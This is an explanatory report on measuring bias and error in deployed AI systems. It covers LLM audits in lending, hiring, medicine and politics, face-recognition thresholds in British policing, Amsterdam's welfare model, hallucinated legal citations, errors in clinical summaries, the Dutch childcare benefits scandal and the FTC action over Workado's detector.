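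Three of the four models rejected the version from the minority neighbourhood more often. The largest gap was in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B rejected 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods and 34.0% of the same applications from white neighbourhoods. The same model showed the strongest preference for Black names in Gao and colleagues' hiring test. Instructions to avoid bias did not reliably narrow the gap and sometimes widened it.

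The fourth model, Mistral 7B, rejected the two versions at nearly equal rates. But when it rejected both, it usually listed more reasons for the minority neighbourhood, which would give the applicant more to fix before reapplying. An audit that compared only the decisions would have missed this difference. The prompts stated the percentage of minority residents, and a lender that left this figure out might get different results.

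Medical audits also conflict. Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* reports that the models recommended scans such as CT or MRI more often for patients with high incomes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models also recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups, although nothing in the clinical details justified the difference.

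In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations. None of their 1,386 comparisons by race and sex showed a difference in pain treatment after they adjusted for the number of tests. The choice of model mattered far more. The same white male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another, so a hospital that checked only for racial bias could approve either one.

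### Whom language models trust

Valeria Lerman and Yaniv Dover of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem studied how language models judge people. They ran more than 43,000 simulated decisions with five models and compared the results with the judgements of about 1,000 people. Each decision was about a person described to the model, such as how much to lend to a small business, how much to donate to a charity's founder, how to rate a boss, or whether a babysitter was trustworthy. The researchers measured trust by the size of the loan or the rating, so the measure doesn't depend on a model feeling anything.

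Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* (2026) reports that models and people both favoured those who seemed competent, honest and well-meaning. But people tended to form a single overall impression, whereas models assessed each quality more or less separately. For example, if a skilled accountant has told a few lies, a person may also doubt the accountant's skill, while a model may lower only its rating of their honesty. Either approach could be better, since dishonesty is sometimes a reason to doubt claims of competence.

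The researchers then compared descriptions that differed only in the person's age, religion or gender. These details affected some models' decisions, especially about money, and sometimes by a large amount. Models often treated older people more favourably, but sometimes less. Religion also affected the amounts of money, while gender mattered only in certain models and scenarios. The same trait sometimes helped a person with one model and hurt them with another, so an applicant's chances could depend on which model a lender used.

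Dover was surprised that the models' biases could be "more systematic, more predictable, and sometimes stronger" than people's. A systematic bias is harder to avoid. Suppose ten lenders have different prejudices, so that some offer an older applicant $500 too much and others $500 too little. The applicant can shop around for a higher offer. But if all ten use a model that deducts $200 for age, every offer will be $200 too low. A predictable bias is also easier to detect and correct, however.

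The comparison with people has a weakness, because nobody in the study lent real money or hired a real babysitter. People who know researchers are watching may hide their prejudices, which would make the models look worse by comparison.

### Comparisons with human discrimination

Hiring offers the best comparison between models and people, because researchers have tested real employers with the same method. Patrick Kline and his colleagues sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, and reported in 2022 that a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap was almost the same. Gao and colleagues describe the model's gap as larger than the human one, but they use a human figure of 1.6 points, which adjusts for differences between employers and occupations.

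Most of the later models had smaller gaps than the employers did, usually in the opposite direction. That is an improvement for Black applicants, but a model that favors Black names still treats people differently because of race. The 12-point gaps that Karvonen and Marks found are much larger than the average gap Kline's team found among employers.

A gap in percentage points also means little without the overall acceptance rate. In a 2004 study, employers called back about 6.5% of applicants with Black names, and the rate for white names was 3.2 points higher, so applicants with white names got about 50% more calls. If a model accepted 56% of Black applicants, the same 3.2-point gap would mean it accepted white applicants only about 6% more often.

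In medicine, Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency patients with similar levels of pain, in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. Their own audit detected no such difference in language models. But the first part of the audit couldn't rule out differences of around 20 percentage points in opioid decisions, nearly twice the gap in the patient study, so it doesn't show that the models were fairer than the doctors.

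Human and AI decisions on mortgages are even harder to compare, because the models in the audit saw only applications that human lenders had already rejected. Their rejection rates are therefore weak evidence of how they would treat ordinary applicants. According to figures that Agarwal and colleagues cite, human lenders rejected 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants in 2023. Some of that gap reflects differences in finances, but part remains after adjusting for income, debt and credit scores.

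### Face recognition and the threshold

Face recognition is the best-known subject of group audits. The software turns each photograph into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, it reports a match. A false match is a reported match between photographs of two different people. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the software miss more true ones.

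The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests face recognition systems for bias. In *FRTE Demographics*, it sets each algorithm's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons of different people produce a false match overall, then measures the rate separately by age, sex and region of birth. Verihubs, a company that sells identity checks, quotes a NIST example in which one threshold produced a false match in 1 of every 25,000 comparisons of Polish men aged 35 to 50, but in about 1 of every 35 comparisons of Nigerian women aged 65 or older, a rate more than 700 times as high.

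Police searches need a far stricter threshold than unlocking a phone does. Britain's Police National Database holds more than 19 million custody photographs. At a rate of 3 in 100,000, a single search would produce about 570 false matches.

The National Physical Laboratory (2025), a British government measurement institute, tested the Cognitec software that searches this database. The table gives the error rates at one of the lower thresholds, measured as the share of searches that return a match for a person who is not in the database. The figures come from the test results as quoted in a news report that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

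| Person in the photograph | Searches with a false match | Per 1,000 searches |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0.4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 40 |
| Black | 5.5% | 55 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 4 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 99 |

The figure for Black people as a whole combines very different results for women and men. Almost all the false matches in that figure were for women, although the rate for Black men was still ten times the rate for white people. An audit that compared only races, or only sexes, would not have shown how badly the software performed on Black women.

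### How the police responded

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, published the results in December 2025 and said it had acted on them. But police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The chiefs' national council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces then complained about getting fewer leads, because the share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The council reversed the decision a month later.

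Some of the matches lost in the fall from 56% to 14% would have been false, so the fall doesn't measure how much useful evidence the police lost. To weigh the decision, the council needed to know how many of the lost matches would have been true. The data protection regulator could not press for that figure at the time because it didn't know about the bias. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator.

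The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, within a range of thresholds, the algorithm found every true match in the laboratory's test and made no false matches for any group. This shows that face recognition can avoid large racial differences in accuracy, but a perfect score suggests that the test was too easy to reveal smaller ones. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) adds that trained operators will check every suggested match, though an operator who sees two similar faces may well agree with the software.

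Live systems, which scan passers-by for people on a watchlist, use different software. POST, the British parliament's science office, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were correct. The ten false alerts are too few to compare groups reliably. Essex Police paused its live cameras after a study found racial bias, although a separate test of the same technology found no statistically significant effect, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*.

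### Political slant

Political bias is harder to measure than errors in face matching, because many political questions have no agreed answer. One common method is to give a language model a political questionnaire. David Rozado reported in 2024 that most of 24 conversational models scored left of centre on 11 such tests. But in the same year, Paul Röttger and his colleagues showed that models' answers to one popular questionnaire changed depending on the wording and on whether the models had to pick an option or could answer freely.

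In a 2025 study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, more than 10,000 Americans rated the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left, though Republicans saw a stronger slant. Instructing the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. Such ratings are imperfect evidence because people tend to see agreement with their own views as objectivity, but that tendency would not explain why Democrats also saw a slant to the left.

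Developers have also created their own tests. In October 2025, OpenAI published one with about 500 questions on 100 topics, some neutral and some politically loaded. It measures faults such as stating political opinions as the model's own or covering only one side. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics, so the second figure understates how often political responses are biased. If 1% of responses were political, fewer than 0.01% of all responses would mean fewer than 1% of political ones.

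Anthropic's paired audit, published the following month, used 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political positions, such as essays for and against a policy, to check whether a model helps equally well with both. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. One of Anthropic's own models did the grading, and all of these models are now old.

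Each of these methods depends on a prior view of what balance is. A questionnaire has a midpoint that its authors chose. Ratings by Americans measure distance from the centre of American politics, which is not the centre in Sweden or India. Anthropic's method assumes that opposite requests deserve equal help, which is reasonable for tax policy but much less so for whether vaccines cause autism. Suppose 60% of voters and 90% of economists oppose a policy. A balanced answer could give the two sides equal space, or divide the space according to the opinions of voters or of economists, and more testing won't show which of these is right.

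In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on "woke AI" that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models should not favour. Its examples of ideological bias all come from the left, so it offers developers little guidance on what would count as a slant to the right. The two requirements can also conflict. If the evidence on a disputed question strongly supports one party's position, a truthful answer will seem partisan to the other party.

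### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to make its Smart Check model fair from the start. The model was meant to take over from caseworkers in deciding which welfare applications to investigate for errors or fraud. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project in 2025. The model learned from about 3,400 earlier investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before, but not their gender, age or nationality.

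The first version was still biased, wrongly flagging applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. Leaving out nationality had not prevented this, presumably because other facts about the applicants were correlated with nationality. The developers changed how much weight each group's records had in training, and the gap largely disappeared in further tests.

In 2023 Amsterdam tried the corrected model on about 1,600 real applications. The model was still biased, but now it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It also flagged more people than the city had hoped and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems. The city ended the project that November.

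Distribution shift may explain part of the reversal. The training records covered people whom the city had already chosen to investigate, while the pilot covered new applicants. Chance may also have contributed, because few people are wrongly flagged in a pilot of this size. Suppose 150 eligible people in each of two groups applied, and the model wrongly flagged 45 (30%) in one group and 33 (22%) in the other. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in nine.

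The city's Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, objected to any use of an algorithm to look for suspects among people applying for help. Equal error rates across groups would not have resolved that objection. Ending the project also did not settle whether the existing procedure was fair, since caseworkers still chose whom to investigate and can be biased too.

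## Errors recorded in use

Amsterdam found its model's faults in a pilot and abandoned the model. Other faults appear only after a system is in general use, when a court rules on a false citation, a regulator investigates a company, or journalists and doctors check a sample of outputs. Some of these records give an error rate, such as 20 faulty answers in every 100, while others give only a count of known errors. A count proves that an error happens and often shows its consequences, but it can't show how likely the next output is to be wrong, because nobody knows how many outputs there were or how many errors went unnoticed.

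### Chatbots and the news

In 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact spent ten weeks asking leading chatbots the same questions every day. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the project's first report, covers 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on questions that matter to democracy.

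The chatbots answered many questions accurately and reliably, and none repeated the central false claims about the more sensitive topics. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current or did not account for a change in a policy or figure. Several also gave a single rule for the whole United Kingdom when its four nations have different ones, which could mislead someone about a benefit or a legal right. Inconsistent answers were rarer, though one model's answer became completely incoherent.

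Full Fact sums up these failures with phrases such as "a handful of cases" rather than a rate or a count. Even an exact percentage would describe only the 22 questions Full Fact chose. Repeating the questions daily is still useful, because someone who tested a chatbot only once, on a day when it answered correctly, would have missed an error that users saw the day before.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a much larger study that provides error rates. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. The table gives the main results from that report and a figure for less serious faults that ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes from the study.

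| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any problem, however small | 81% |
| At least one significant problem | 45% |
| Serious sourcing problem | 31% |
| Major accuracy problem | 20% |

The 45% of answers with a significant problem could include correct answers with a missing or misleading source. The 20% with major accuracy problems, such as invented details or old news presented as current, is closer to what most people mean by wrong answers.

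Gemini also raised the overall rate substantially. It had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. The other three assistants averaged about 35%, assuming all four answered the same number of questions.

The study has no human baseline, since nobody asked the same journalists to mark news articles by the same standards. In 2005 the journalism researcher Scott Maier reported that people named as sources in local stories in 14 American newspapers had found errors in 61% of the stories. His judges and standards were different, so the two studies can't show whether AI is worse, but his result makes the 81% figure less striking. The broadcasters also compete with AI assistants for audiences, which gave them some interest in a bad result.

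The study's models are also out of date. The share of answers to the BBC's questions that had significant problems had already fallen from 51% in a study published in February 2025 to 37% in this one. The EBU and BBC nevertheless concluded that assistants were "still not a reliable way to access and consume news". That was a reasonable judgement of the products they tested, but models have since improved so much on benchmarks of factual knowledge that it needs a new test. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

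### Invented cases in court filings

In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited at least six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. When challenged, the lawyers had supplied the text of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge attached one of the fake decisions to the ruling as a warning. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the two main American legal databases then imported the fake decision's text, with links to other fake cases, and took a few days to remove it.

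Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, the best-known list of court cases involving material made up by AI. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on such material, and a few in which the use of AI was alleged but never confirmed. The latest total is 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

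| Date | Cases in the database | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| June 9, 2025 | 149 | |
| December 16, 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 | 4.6 |

The total is a count, so it can rise while models improve. Suppose people file 100,000 documents written with AI in one year, 1% of them cite an invented case, and courts notice and mention 40% of those. The database gains 400 cases. The next year people file 400,000 such documents and only 0.5% cite an invented case. If courts still notice and mention 40% of those, the database gains 800 cases, although each document is half as likely to cite an invented case.

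The count of court cases involving AI hallucinations rose from 149 to 690 in about six months. The problem itself may have been accelerating, but more people were also using AI, and judges and opposing lawyers had learned to look for fakes. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) treated the rise as an acceleration in the problem itself.

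The quarterly number of cases has since fallen. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. That is plausible, especially since cases fell while lawyers seem to be using AI more. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But lawyers may also be checking citations more carefully, perhaps because courts are making them do so. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filings to include verification that the authorities cited exist.

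Some of the decline may also disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. The figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, assuming the figures go by the date of the decision. But the database held only 690 cases in mid-December 2025. The last two weeks of that month can't account for many of the other 254, so most must be older decisions that he found later. If late discoveries add 16% to the figure for the third quarter of 2026, it will equal the second quarter's present figure.

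The court that hears a case also affects whether the case is counted. UNC Law Library reports that in June 2026 about 720 of the American cases in Charlotin's database came from federal courts and 340 from state courts, even though state courts handle far more cases. Federal decisions are easier to find and search, which probably explains much of the difference. By the week of that count, the legal database Lexis had attached warnings about suspect citations to 889 cases, and Westlaw had attached them to 797.

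The lists are also a poor basis for comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves. In the American cases, about 60% of those responsible had no lawyer and 40% were lawyers. A British list has 100 entries, 64 involving people or companies representing themselves and 18 involving lawyers. Lee (2026) warns in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that these figures do not show which group makes errors at a higher rate. To calculate the rates, researchers would need to know how many filings each group writes with AI. The British list also includes suspected and disputed cases.

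Charlotin thinks there aren't many cases, "all things considered". UNC Law Library is more worried, because the lists include only fakes that were caught and that a court mentioned. Both views fit the evidence. The count is small compared with the number of court filings, but a missed fake could still affect a ruling.

In a 2025 article cited by UNC Law Library, Varun Magesh and colleagues found that specialised legal research tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of responses, even though the tools retrieve real legal documents before answering. The rate comes from test questions rather than actual use, and the tools are now old. A lawyer who looks up every case before filing would catch most of the invented ones, but might miss a real case that the tool had misdescribed.

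### Summaries of patient records

Hospitals increasingly use language models to summarise patients' records. Epic, which makes the sepsis alerts discussed earlier, said in January 2026 that people used its patient summaries more than 16 million times a month, according to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026). At that scale, one serious error in every 10,000 summaries would mean more than 1,600 serious errors a month.

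*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) gives an early estimate of the error rate. Most of the researchers work for Tortus AI, which develops software that writes up consultations. They tried 18 configurations, and clinicians checked the 12,999 sentences the models produced. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that 1.47% of the sentences (about 191) contained hallucinations, and that 44% of those hallucinations (about 84) were serious. Omissions were more common, at 3.45%.

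An error rate per sentence sounds lower than the rate per document for the same errors. If each sentence in a 30-sentence note had an independent 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, about 36% of notes would contain at least one, and about 18% would contain a serious one. Errors probably cluster in some notes, which would lower both figures.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) found hallucinations in 42% of 100 summaries by GPT-4, now an old model. Most of the errors had little potential for harm, with an average score of 0.57 on a scale that goes up to 7. The study counted by document, and another 2025 model might have looked far better or worse simply because its testers counted by a different unit.

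In August 2026, Bodanki and colleagues released a preprint on Epic's IP Insights, a tool built into patients' records that hospitals were using. They examined 706 summaries from a system of seven hospitals, splitting them into small factual statements and using an AI detector to look for hallucinations. In 671 summaries with 40,452 statements, the detector flagged 11.79% of the statements, or about seven per summary, according to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026).

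Yesil Science describes nearly one in eight facts as "fabricated", which assumes that every fact the detector flagged was a hallucination. The researchers had compared the detector with doctors on 295 statements from five other summaries, and the two disagreed on nine. Assuming the detector made errors at the same rate in the main test, the true hallucination rate would be about 9% if all nine were false alarms, and about 15% if all nine were missed hallucinations. The real uncertainty is wider, because five summaries are very few for estimating a detector's error rate.

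Even 9% is about six times the rate in the Tortus study. The two studies differed in their units, their tasks and how they found errors, so the higher rate doesn't show that medical AI got worse. Writing up one consultation is easier than summarising a hospital record that may run to hundreds of notes.

The Epic tool drew on an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. Hospital notes often repeat one another, so a good summary doesn't need all of them, and this figure alone doesn't measure how much important information the tool left out. Its inconsistency is more worrying. When the researchers compared 385 pairs of original and regenerated summaries, only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning, so a doctor who asked twice could often get a different account of the same patient.

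Clinicians seem to have noticed some of these problems. In a survey, 97.8% found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little checking.

Those studies don't include a count of the mistakes doctors make when they write such summaries themselves. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* describes a pilot that compared AI and physician drafts for 100 hospital admissions. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI's drafts than of the physicians' drafts, but senior doctors who reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in the AI's. How little editing the drafts received was therefore a misleading measure of their quality in this pilot.

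Doctors in a ten-week pilot at Stanford were more positive. They received AI drafts overnight and could use, edit or ignore them. They reported missing information (25%), factual mistakes (20%) and made-up content (2%). The researchers concluded that such tools could work with "minimal safety risk", as quoted by epocrates, a medical reference service. But these figures depend on doctors noticing errors, and the NYU pilot suggests that polished drafts make errors easier to miss.

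Voluntary reports are even weaker evidence. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (2025) describes an AI assistant that a European university hospital first gave to 28 doctors and then to the whole hospital, where 1,028 people used it. Feedback fell after the pilot even though there were far more users, so someone counting complaints might have thought the assistant was improving.

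### Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros each. An algorithm contributed to the harm but does not by itself explain most of it, even though people often cite the scandal as an example of what a biased algorithm can do.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model that gave applications a risk score, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly, so they had little chance of spotting a bad reason. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality data had been unlawful and discriminatory.

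The tax authority interpreted the law to mean that parents who could not account for part of their childcare costs had no right to any benefit for that year. A parent who had received €10,000 but had failed to pay €500 of their own contribution could have to repay all €10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this interpretation until 2019. Officials also classed many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders and refused them payment plans on that basis.

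Officials selected many of the victims without using the model. When they suspected a childcare agency of fraud, they sometimes stopped benefits for all the parents who used it. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 blamed ministers, civil servants, parliament and the courts, and the government resigned in January 2021.

The number of victims is therefore a count of people harmed by the whole system, and dividing it by the number of applications would not give the model's error rate. A fairer model would have flagged parents more evenly, but some innocent parents would still have faced the same procedure. Under a more proportionate rule, a wrongly flagged parent might only have been asked for a missing receipt.

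### A detector advertised as 98% accurate

AI systems can also be less accurate in use than their suppliers claim. Workado, an American company, sold a detector meant to distinguish AI-written text from human writing, and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive advertising, brought a complaint against the company. The agency said independent testing had found the detector 53% accurate on general-purpose content.

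An extreme case of distribution shift caused the errors in Workado's AI-content detector. Workado said it had developed the detector with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025), the FTC alleged that Workado trained the detector only on academic abstracts and text generated by ChatGPT. Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy.

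The FTC approved a final order against Workado on August 28, 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado may no longer advertise the accuracy of its detectors without competent and reliable evidence. It must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and submit compliance reports. Because Workado settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

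An FTC official said the product "did no better than a coin toss", but the 53% figure may not mean that. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) describes it as accuracy on AI-generated text. If so, 53% is the share of AI writing that the detector flags, and its usefulness also depends on how often it flags human writing. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays and the detector flags 53 of them. If it also flags 1% of the 900 human essays, 85% of its flags are correct. If it instead flags 53% of the human essays, as a biased coin would, only 10% of its flags are correct, which is no better than picking essays at random. Neither case would justify the 98% claim, but in the first a flag would still be fairly good evidence that AI wrote the essay.

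Other detectors have flagged many human-written texts as AI-written. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023, after reporting that the tool identified 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. If it had been used on the same 1,000 essays, about three in four of its flags would have been wrong. That year, Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native English speakers.

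Detection has since improved. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found that the best of several commercial detectors almost never mistook human writing for AI writing, or the reverse, on medium-length and long passages, so a claim of 98% accuracy is no longer implausible. A teacher considering a detector still needs to know its false-alarm rate on essays like their students', including those written in a second language.
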